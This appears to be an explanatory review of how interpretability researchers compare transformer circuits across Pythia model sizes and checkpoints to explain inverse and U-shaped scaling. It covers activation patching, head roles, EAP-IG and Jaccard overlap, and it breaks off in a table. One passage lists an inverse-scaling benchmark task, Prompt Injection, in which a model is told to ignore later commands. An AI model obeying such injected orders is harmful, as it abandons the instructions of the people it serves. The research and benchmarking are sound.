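# Comparing Circuits Across Model Sizes and Training Checkpoints to Explain Scaling Trends

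## What are circuits and model suites?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, the computation inside a trained neural network. Some researchers compare that computation across language models of different sizes, and across copies of one model from different points in its training, to explain why behaviour changes with scale. Suppose a small model makes an error that a larger or longer-trained one does not. The mechanism that produced the error may be gone, or it may still be there but outweighed by another part of the network, in which case a slightly different prompt could bring the error back. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from test scores alone, since the answer is correct in both. To do so, they need a way to identify the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour (a circuit) and a set of models similar enough for a fair comparison (a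 model suite).

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in the form that later circuit studies adopted. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later layer adds its output.

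Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it takes from them and writes at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can estimate how much a single head contributed to one token's score, or replace that head's contribution without changing the other heads in its layer.

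### Finding a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

The behaviour they studied was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They scored it by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. This measure is generous because it ignores every other word in the vocabulary,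 and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same task and model, probably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other word.

To find the components involved, researchers use activation patching: they copy a component's output from one run of the model into another and see what happens to the answer. The method needs a second, corrupted sentence. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, change a single word, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. The experiment then takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay them out:

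1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence while the researcher saves the output of each attention head. The logit difference favours "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered sentence. The logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John", turns negative.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the version from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as normal.

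If the answer swings back towards "Mary", the head carries information that separates the two sentences. The usual measure of the swing is

restored effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. With invented numbers: if the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0.7, the restored effect is 4.2 / 7, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. (The same ratio serves for quite different tasks, such as character counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026).) Repeating the third run for every head gives a map of the heads that matter.

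This experiment can miss heads that belong to a circuit. Zhang and Nanda ran it on 500 IOI prompts and flagged heads whose effect was two standard deviations from the average. All the flagged heads were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found, but swapping the name picked up only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Finding the rest took a good deal of manual inspection and path patching, a finer technique that changes what one head sends to one chosen destination.

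The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can do a job alone. Breaking one of them then has no effect, so a researcher who only tests necessity will miss both. The choice of corrupted sentence also limits what the experiment can detect. The swap above keeps both names in the first clause, so it traces how the model determines which of them is the indirect object. It cannot detect a component that only registers that some name should come next, because that component behaves identically in both sentences.

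A cruder alternative is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues tested their finished circuit by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. How well a circuit preserves the full model's performance is called its faithfulness. Tigges and colleagues find circuits with an automated search, then test faithfulness by feeding corrupted activations into everything outside the circuit. They accept a circuit that keeps at least 80% of performance.

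A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the original effect. They also left the MLP blocks alone, although removing all of those after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The IOI circuit is therefore a good but partial account of GPT-2 small, and the same limitation applies to any circuit from another model it is compared with.

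### Head roles

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name. A six-layer model has no head at that position, but it might well have one that does the same job. Comparisons across models therefore rely on component roles, meaning what a head does regardless of its position.

| Head role | What the head does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it | After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", promotes "sat" |
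| Duplicate-token | Detects that the current token has occurred before, and passes on where | At the second "John", attends to the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns name-mover heads away from the repeated name | At "to", reduces their attention to "John" |
| Name-mover | Attends to a name and raises its logit | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the logit of an earlier token that the model is about to repeat | After "All's fair in love and", lowers "love", which helps "war" |
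| Successor | Promotes the next item in an ordered series | Turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" |

In GPT-2 small, the heads in the first four roles work in sequence. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads signal that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads send much the same signal in another way. S-inhibition heads move this signal to the final word, "to", where it shifts the name-mover heads' attention mostly to "Mary". The name-mover heads then copy what they attend to.

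*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Inside the IOI circuit, though, the same heads serve as pointers to a repeated name. Counting induction heads in two models can therefore show that both have this behaviour available, but not what either model uses it for.

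Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently lowered the score of the right name, but could only guess why. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on the kind of ordinary text GPT-2 trained on. They attributed 76.9% of its effect to lowering the scores of tokens that earlier layers were about to repeat. This reduces the model's errors on ordinary text but hurts its performance on IOI, where the right answer is itself a repeat. A head can thus keep the same role but help on one prompt and hurt on another, which is relevant whenever a model gets worse at something as it grows.

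*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) classifies an attention head as a successor head if it promotes the correct next item above every other item in its series for more than half of a fixed list of numbers, days, months and letters. Heads that pass this test have been found in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that had previously done little took over the copying. With this redundancy, a circuit can lose a head between two checkpoints without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

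The circuit did at least suggest a way to make the model fail. The relay depends on exactly one name occurring twice, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well ("Mary had a good day"). The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and that their analysis does not fully cover what the S-inhibition heads do on them. Still, this is a small example of using a circuit to explain an error, because they identified a mechanism, worked out a condition under which it should break, and tested it.

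### The Pythia suite

To see what changes with scale, researchers use a model suite, a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe and data. Suites often include checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suite used in much of the work on circuits and scale, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order.

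Every model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, before any training; ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512; and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, regardless of model size, so every model has trained on about 4.2 billion tokens by step 2,000 and 299.9 billion by step 143,000.

The Pythia suite has no checkpoints between step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion). Tigges and colleagues put the emergence of induction heads at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, a range that contains only two checkpoints. A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That version holds about 207 billion tokens, so training begins a second pass through the data at around step 98,700. Some early releases of three of the model sizes used batches twice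 as large. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI (the research group behind Pythia) relabelled those checkpoints so that each step name corresponds to the same number of tokens across releases.

If the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models behave differently at step 2,000, the cause cannot be different training text, because both have trained on the same data. Anyone can also rebuild the exact training stream, so researchers can change the data and measure the effect. Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, swapped masculine pronouns for feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training at four sizes. Stereotyped answers on a test of gender stereotypes in occupations fell at every size. This experiment provides causal evidence about the data, which comparing unrelated models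 could not.

Much else varies between model sizes. The architecture and learning rates in the table come from Biderman and colleagues, and the last column is 299.9 billion tokens divided by the nominal model size.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10.0 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 6.0 | 1,900 |
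| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 3.0 | 730 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2.0 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1.2 | 25 |

The 1B model is hard to compare with the others. It has a third as many heads as the 410M model, each of them much wider, and it trained in a different number format because the usual one caused an unrecoverable failure late in the run. If a circuit has fewer heads at 1B than at 410M, these differences might be the only reason. The original release also has only one training run per size on each version of the data, so chance differences between runs are hard to separate from effects of size.

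The last column shows the more serious problem. All eight models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones received far more training relative to their size, about 4,300 tokens per parameter at 70M against 25 at 12B. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors when measuring size, which widens the spread from roughly 170-fold to 600-fold. It is hard to say whether this affects behaviour, but at least one result suggests it might. In the tasks that Tigges and colleagues tracked, the only marked decline late in training was in the 70M model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. The model could have had too little capacity for the task, or it could have been trained too much for the capacity it had.

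Checkpoints partly solve this problem. At step 1,000, the 70M model has been trained on about 30 tokens per parameter, close to the 12B model's final figure, so a researcher can compare that checkpoint with the fully trained 12B model. But the small model has then been trained on less than 1% as much text as the large one, so this comparison gives up the shared data that made the suite attractive. Comparing the models after the same number of tokens keeps the data the same but leaves tokens per parameter uncontrolled. A difference between circuits that appears in both comparisons is easier to attribute to size than one that appears in only one.

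## Which language model failures worsen and then fade with scale?

Language models usually get better at a task with more parameters, data or compute. On some tasks accuracy falls instead, which is called inverse scaling. On some of those, accuracy recovers at larger scales, which is called U-shaped scaling. The evidence for these patterns is limited. Before researchers look for circuits behind such a failure, they need to know which tasks show it, over what range of model sizes, and whether the same decline happens within a single training run.

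### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the public contest that produced most of the known cases. Entrants submitted datasets on which larger models did worse. The organisers ran them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including several private series, so that entrants could not tailor their examples to one series' quirks. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. None met the criteria for a higher prize, and many of the tasks had no convincing link to real-world harm. On every winning task, crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked, so wrong answer keys do not explain the declines.

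One prompt from Memo Trap, a winning task, reads: 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The test compares the model's probabilities for "heavy", which the instruction makes correct, and "fonder", which completes the proverb. Larger models more often assign the memorised ending the higher probability, and GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model. The logit difference between the correct and memorised endings can measure this, as on IOI, and it turns negative on more prompts as models grow.

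McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Strong prior: memorised text outweighs the instruction. Besides Memo Trap, this covers Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence exactly, typo included), Redefine (treat π as 462, then give its first digit) and Prompt Injection (obey an early order to ignore later commands).
- Unwanted imitation: the model reproduces mistakes that are common in its training text. The one example is Modus Tollens, a form of logical inference that people often get wrong.
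- Distractor task: the prompt resembles an easier task with a different answer. In NeQA, "not" reverses the answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question. Sig Figs asks for rounding to significant figures and offers rounding to decimal places as the wrong option. Into the Unknown asks which of two facts would add useful information to a story, and the wrong one repeats the story. Pattern Match Suppression asks the model to break a repeating pattern.
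- Spurious few-shot examples: the worked examples in the prompt are correct but share a misleading feature. In Hindsight Neglect, every example shows a good bet that paid off or a bad bet that lost, and the final question separates the two. In Repetitive Algebra, copying the most recent answer gives the wrong result.

Researchers inferred these causes from the wording of the tasks and the shape of the curves, without examining the models' internals. The explanation for Pattern Match Suppression comes closest to identifying a mechanism. The prompt in this task asks for an unexpected ending, so the correct continuation of "A, B, A, B, A" is another "A". McKenzie and colleagues connect the usual wrong answer, "B", to induction heads, because "B" followed each earlier "A".

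### Recovery in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a series of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, on the same eleven tasks with the same prompts. Training the largest model took about 2,530 zettaFLOPs (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations), roughly five times the compute used for any model in the contest. Performance became U-shaped on six tasks, stayed inverse on four and improved throughout on one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss (lower is better).

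| Task | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Distractor task | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Spurious few-shot | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
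| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | Spurious few-shot | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

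Even when performance recovers with scale, the failure rarely disappears. Accuracy ends higher than it started only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On NeQA and Memo Trap, the 540B model still scores about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The labels are also less certain than they look, since each curve has only four points. Prompt Injection is labeled inverse even though its loss improves at the last step. The models also differ in training data as well as size, with the 1B model trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. For Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, the curve falls only between 1B and 8B, so the fall mixes the effects of size and data.

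When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompt, the scaling trends on all four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. On NeQA, this raised the 540B model's accuracy from 40.0% to 52.7%, and an example with written-out reasoning raised it to 89.0%. The parameters were identical, so the largest model could already solve most of these questions when it had room to write out intermediate steps. Its failure therefore depends partly on which computation the default prompt triggers.

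### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggest that the U shape arises because each task contains a true task and an easier distractor task. On Memo Trap, the distractor is reciting the quote. Small models can do neither and score around chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor and score below chance. Large models can do both and give the answer to the true task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They apply it to all eleven tasks, including those that McKenzie and colleagues attribute to strong priors or imitation, so the two classifications overlap. For example, a memorised proverb is both a strong prior and a distractor.

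The hypothesis fits some of the curves badly. The smallest PaLM model scores well above chance on Resisting Correction (92.6%) and Redefine (71.5%). Simple copying gives the right answer on Resisting Correction, and even small models can copy. Accuracy on that task may therefore fall because a newer mechanism that favours correct spelling overrides copying. On NeQA, the small models seem to have no working mechanism to override. Accuracy would fall with scale in either case, but the circuits in the small model would differ.

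In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) came closer to a test by splitting the task of answering negated questions into two skills. They measured how often a model correctly answered questions without the negation, and how often it could tell those questions from their negated versions. In two series of GPT-3 models, the first skill improved roughly linearly with scale, while the second stayed low and then rose steeply in an S-shaped curve.

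These two trends are enough to produce a U. Let *a* be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly and *n* the probability that it takes the negation into account. With two options, and treating the two skills as independent for simplicity,

accuracy on the negated question = *na* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

The second term covers cases where the model misses the negation but is right by accident, because it would have got the original question wrong. As long as the model misses most negations, knowing more facts makes it wrong more often. In an invented example, a small model with *a* = 0.6 and *n* = 0.1 scores 42%. A medium one with *a* = 0.8 and *n* = 0.2 scores 32%, even though it is better at both skills. A large one with *a* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.9 scores 82%.

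The position of the steep rise determines the shape of the curve. Researchers see inverse scaling if the rise lies above the largest model in a series, steady improvement if it lies below the smallest, and a U-shaped curve if it falls in between. Stronger prompts moved the rise to smaller models. GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, a U-shaped curve with a hint, and steady improvement with worked reasoning.

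This is the best behavioural account of any of the Prize tasks, but it has limits. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from a subset whose original versions already showed clear improvement with scale, which makes the decline easier to see. A model that can tell two questions apart when asked may not use that distinction when it answers one of them. We also can't tell from the curves whether the steep rise comes from a new component or from an existing one that begins to outweigh competing components.

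### Declines during Pythia's training

The contest and the PaLM results mostly compare finished models of different sizes. The same failure might also develop while one model trains. That would be more useful for circuit research, because a researcher could follow the same attention head across checkpoints instead of matching heads by role between models.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, looked for declines along both axes in Pythia. They tested all eight sizes at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens, with each checkpoint except the last at double the tokens of the one before. Their twelve tasks were the ten multiple-choice winners of the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer facts to popular misconceptions. For each task they fitted a linear regression to the 64 accuracy scores:

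accuracy = β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens)

All variables were standardised. A negative β₁ means larger models do worse, and a negative β₂ means models get worse as they train. The interaction, β₃, shows whether the effect of training depends on size. If β₂ and β₃ are both negative, larger models decline faster. The table gives each coefficient's t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. An asterisk marks p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests.

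| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (several true answers) | −24.72* | −23.89* | −12.02* |
| TruthfulQA (one true answer) | −10.90* | −11.45* | −2.97* |
| Memo Trap | −10.05* | −11.34* | −9.71* |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20* | −9.58* | −6.37* |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22* | −4.69* | −2.88* |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13* | 5.63* | −1.89 |
| NeQA | 0.79 | −0.08 | 2.45* |
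| Into the Unknown | −0.31 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Modus Tollens | −0.16 | −2.13 | −1.50 |
| Repetitive Algebra | −0.49 | −2.11 | −1.00 |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 |
| Sig Figs | −0.59 | −0.74 | −1.46 |

Accuracy on the first five tasks fell with size and with training, and it fell faster in larger models. The t-values probably overstate the certainty, because the regression treats all 64 scores as independent even though neighbouring checkpoints of the same model resemble each other. This hardly matters for Memo Trap and TruthfulQA because the effects are so large, but it matters more for Hindsight Neglect.

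A straight-line fit can also miss a late reversal. Performance on Resisting Correction improved overall with both model size and training, but the 12B model, which had been among the best, got worse late in its run. Michaelov and Bergen saw similar late declines in the 12B model on Repetitive Algebra and in the two largest models on Redefine. Any of these declines could be an accident of a single training run.

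McKenzie and colleagues found much the same in a separate series of Anthropic models, each tested at 15 points in training, up to 400 billion tokens. On Memo Trap, the larger models improved at first and then declined. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around 1 billion tokens in every model but the smallest, where it dropped later. Tigges and colleagues place the emergence of induction heads in Pythia slightly after the 1 billion mark, at 2 to 5 billion tokens. The close timing suggests that the two might be linked, but the models differ and nobody has shown that the heads caused the drop. Michaelov and Bergen could not have seen such a drop because their first checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens.

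The Pythia models show little of the recovery, whether compared across sizes or across training checkpoints. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Pythia 12B took about 22 zettaFLOPs to train, compared with 37 for PaLM 8B and 290 for PaLM 62B. On each of the six U-shaped tasks, PaLM's accuracy was lowest at one of those two sizes. McKenzie and colleagues warn that compute is a rough guide across different model series, but Pythia probably ends before most of these curves turn upwards. Researchers can use it to study how failures grow on these tasks, but to study a failure that also fades they have had to use other cases, mainly a period of below-chance accuracy on IOI during Pythia's training.

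### Effects of the metric

Some sharp trends may come from scoring rules that make steady improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. For example, if an answer has five tokens and the test requires all of them to be right, raising the accuracy on each token from 60% to 90% raises the score from 8% to 59%.

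Most Prize tasks require a choice between short options, so errors do not multiply in this way. But accuracy still has a threshold, and a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability of the right option turns a correct answer into an error. The clearest case is Modus Tollens, where the right answer to every question is "Yes", so a slight change in a model's preference for "Yes" over "No" can flip its answers on the entire dataset. McKenzie and colleagues saw accuracy on this task flip several times within single training runs and suspected this was the cause. The change in PaLM's accuracy from 100% to 0% and back to 76% is therefore poor evidence of a reasoning failure that worsens and then fades.

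The other declines are harder to dismiss. On a two-option question, a correct answer becomes an error only if the right option becomes less probable relative to the wrong one, so the threshold can exaggerate a decline but not create one. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on 14,042 general-knowledge questions using a continuous score, −(*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability of the right option as a share of all the listed options. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose with compute. One such question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation.

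However, the way Wu and Lo grouped their questions accounts for some of this. They defined hard questions as those on which the smaller models scored worst. If the smallest models are near chance on every question, this definition selects questions on which somewhat larger models did worse than chance, which builds part of the decline into the groups. The recovery in models that weren't used to select the questions is real, but some of it would be regression to the mean.

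There is better evidence that sudden improvements can persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found the same tipping points on two exam benchmarks with both accuracy and continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, their scores fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. If a suite has only one run per size, a dip at one size could therefore be bad luck, whichever metric is used.

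### Newer models and newer cases

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. Much of the original failure has disappeared in models of that generation, but these results do not complete the curves of performance against model size, because Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning and the models differ from PaLM in far more than scale.

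Researchers did find new tasks on which longer reasoning hurts performance. On a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning changes only the text the model has to process. Its parameters stay the same, and so do the circuits available to it, which makes this a different problem from inverse scaling with size.

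Inverse scaling with model size was first reported on purpose-built tasks and has since been reported on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems. The paper attributes the effect to larger models overthinking because of how the question is asked, not to a lack of ability. This fits the PaLM results, where changing the prompt often reversed the trend.

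Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models from four families that take both images and text. They compared pairs of models within each family on narrow categories of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of these, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% on jigsaw puzzles and a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 60%. Among the combinations of family and category that included such a case, 87% had accuracy curves that changed direction at least once as model size increased.

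Those changes of direction are weak evidence of U-shaped scaling, because chance variation between models would also produce them. Only 133 of the 375 cases reached p < 0.05, even before correction for multiple comparisons. Thirteen categories showed the effect in at least three families, which is harder to explain by chance. But models within these families can differ in training data and image processing as well as in size, and the 30-billion-parameter model in the jigsaw example uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. A circuit comparison between them would have to account for all of those differences.

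## How can circuits in different models and checkpoints be compared?

Layer and head numbers identify the same attention head across checkpoints of one training run, but they can't be used to match heads between models. Head 5 of layer 8 in Pythia 410M is the same head at step 2,000 and at step 143,000, although its weights have changed. Pythia 160M also has a head 5 in layer 8, but there is no reason to expect it to do the same job. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and layer 8 is near the end of the 12-layer 160M model but in the first half of the 24-layer 410M model. The same problem arises between models with identical layouts. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads, but their weights come from separate training runs, so heads with the same numbers can't be assumed to do the same job.

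### Levels of comparison

Whether two circuits count as the same therefore depends on the level at which researchers describe them.

| Level | What has to match | Between checkpoints | Between model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes or edges | The same heads, MLP blocks or connections | Yes | No |
| Component roles | Heads that do the same jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm | The same roles feeding each other in the same order | Yes | Yes |
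| Learned features | The same concepts inside the components | Yes | Only after matching features |
| Causal effects | The same response to an intervention | Yes | Only for interventions defined by role |

Learned features are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one concept. They are useful for comparison because a single head often does several unrelated jobs, so two heads can share one job and differ in the rest. Researchers usually extract features by training a second, smaller network on the model's activations, so differences between features can also come from how that network was trained.

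To assign a role to a head in Pythia, Tigges and colleagues required that the head score above 10% on a behavioural test for the role and that ablating it lower the logit difference. For S-inhibition heads, they also checked that removing the positional information these heads send made the name-mover heads attend less to the right name and more to the repeated one. These criteria apply at any model size, but they exclude every head whose removal improves the answer. The exclusion matters little for a task the model does well. A study of a failure that worsens with scale, however, would need to keep those heads because they may be the cause.

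### Scoring edges with EAP-IG

Before comparing circuits, researchers have to find one for each model and checkpoint. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and activation patching tests each one with a separate run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all the edges at once.

Take an edge from component *u* to component *v*. Let *z* be the output of *u* on the clean sentence and *z*′ its output on the corrupted one. Let *L* be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. Corrupting the edge changes the input of *v* by *z*′ − *z*, and the gradient of *L* with respect to that input gives the change in loss per small change in input. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the edge's effect:

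EAP score = (*z*′ − *z*) · ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*)

where *x* is the clean sentence, written as a sequence of token vectors. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

EAP's estimate can be badly wrong if the loss is flat around the clean input. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss is zero while the number is above 0.5, and rises at a rate of 4 per unit as the number falls below 0.5. Corrupting the edge raises the loss by 2, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

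Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two sentences. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

EAP-IG score = (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *x*′ is the corrupted sentence and *m* is the number of blends, which they set to 5. If the number in the example changes in proportion to the blend, the five gradients are −4, −4, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −1.6, by the change of −1 gives a score of 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

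On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits that were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. But EAP-IG did poorly on IOI, the task with the best-understood circuit. Both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real activation patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues corrupted the IOI sentences with a third name instead of swapping the two names, so the shortfall may not apply to Tigges and colleagues' circuits.

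### From scores to a circuit

Tigges and colleagues turn these scores into the smallest circuit they can find that meets their 80% threshold:

1. Score every edge with EAP-IG on a set of example sentences (70 for IOI).
2. Choose a circuit size between one edge and 5% of the model's edges.
3. Select that many edges greedily, by absolute score. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the right answer.
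4. Test the circuit's faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside it.
5. If the circuit meets the threshold, try a smaller size. If it does not, try a larger one.

The last step is a binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, so about 11 tests are enough for 1,600 edges. The search relies on faithfulness rising with circuit size. This is usually true, but adding an edge that works against the right answer lowers faithfulness.

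To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness with the restored-effect ratio from activation patching, replacing the patched run's score with the circuit's. They set their threshold at 85%. Neither 85% nor 80% has a deeper justification as a threshold, and the choice affects what a comparison can detect. With an 80% threshold, a mechanism that contributes little at one checkpoint can fall entirely within the missing 20%, then seem to appear suddenly once it has grown. The threshold is also relative to the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues consider the circuits they found at early checkpoints, when the model can barely do the task, generally meaningless.

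ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole graph and corrupting one edge at a time. If corrupting an edge changes the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes that edge. Each deletion changes the network in which ACDC tests the next edge. When two edges can do the same job, deleting one makes the other look essential, so the final circuit can depend on small differences in the data.

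### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two sets of nodes or edges by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The table shows two invented IOI circuits from different checkpoints of one model, where 7.3 means head 3 of layer 7.

| Role | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
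|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Induction | 4.2 | 5.0 |
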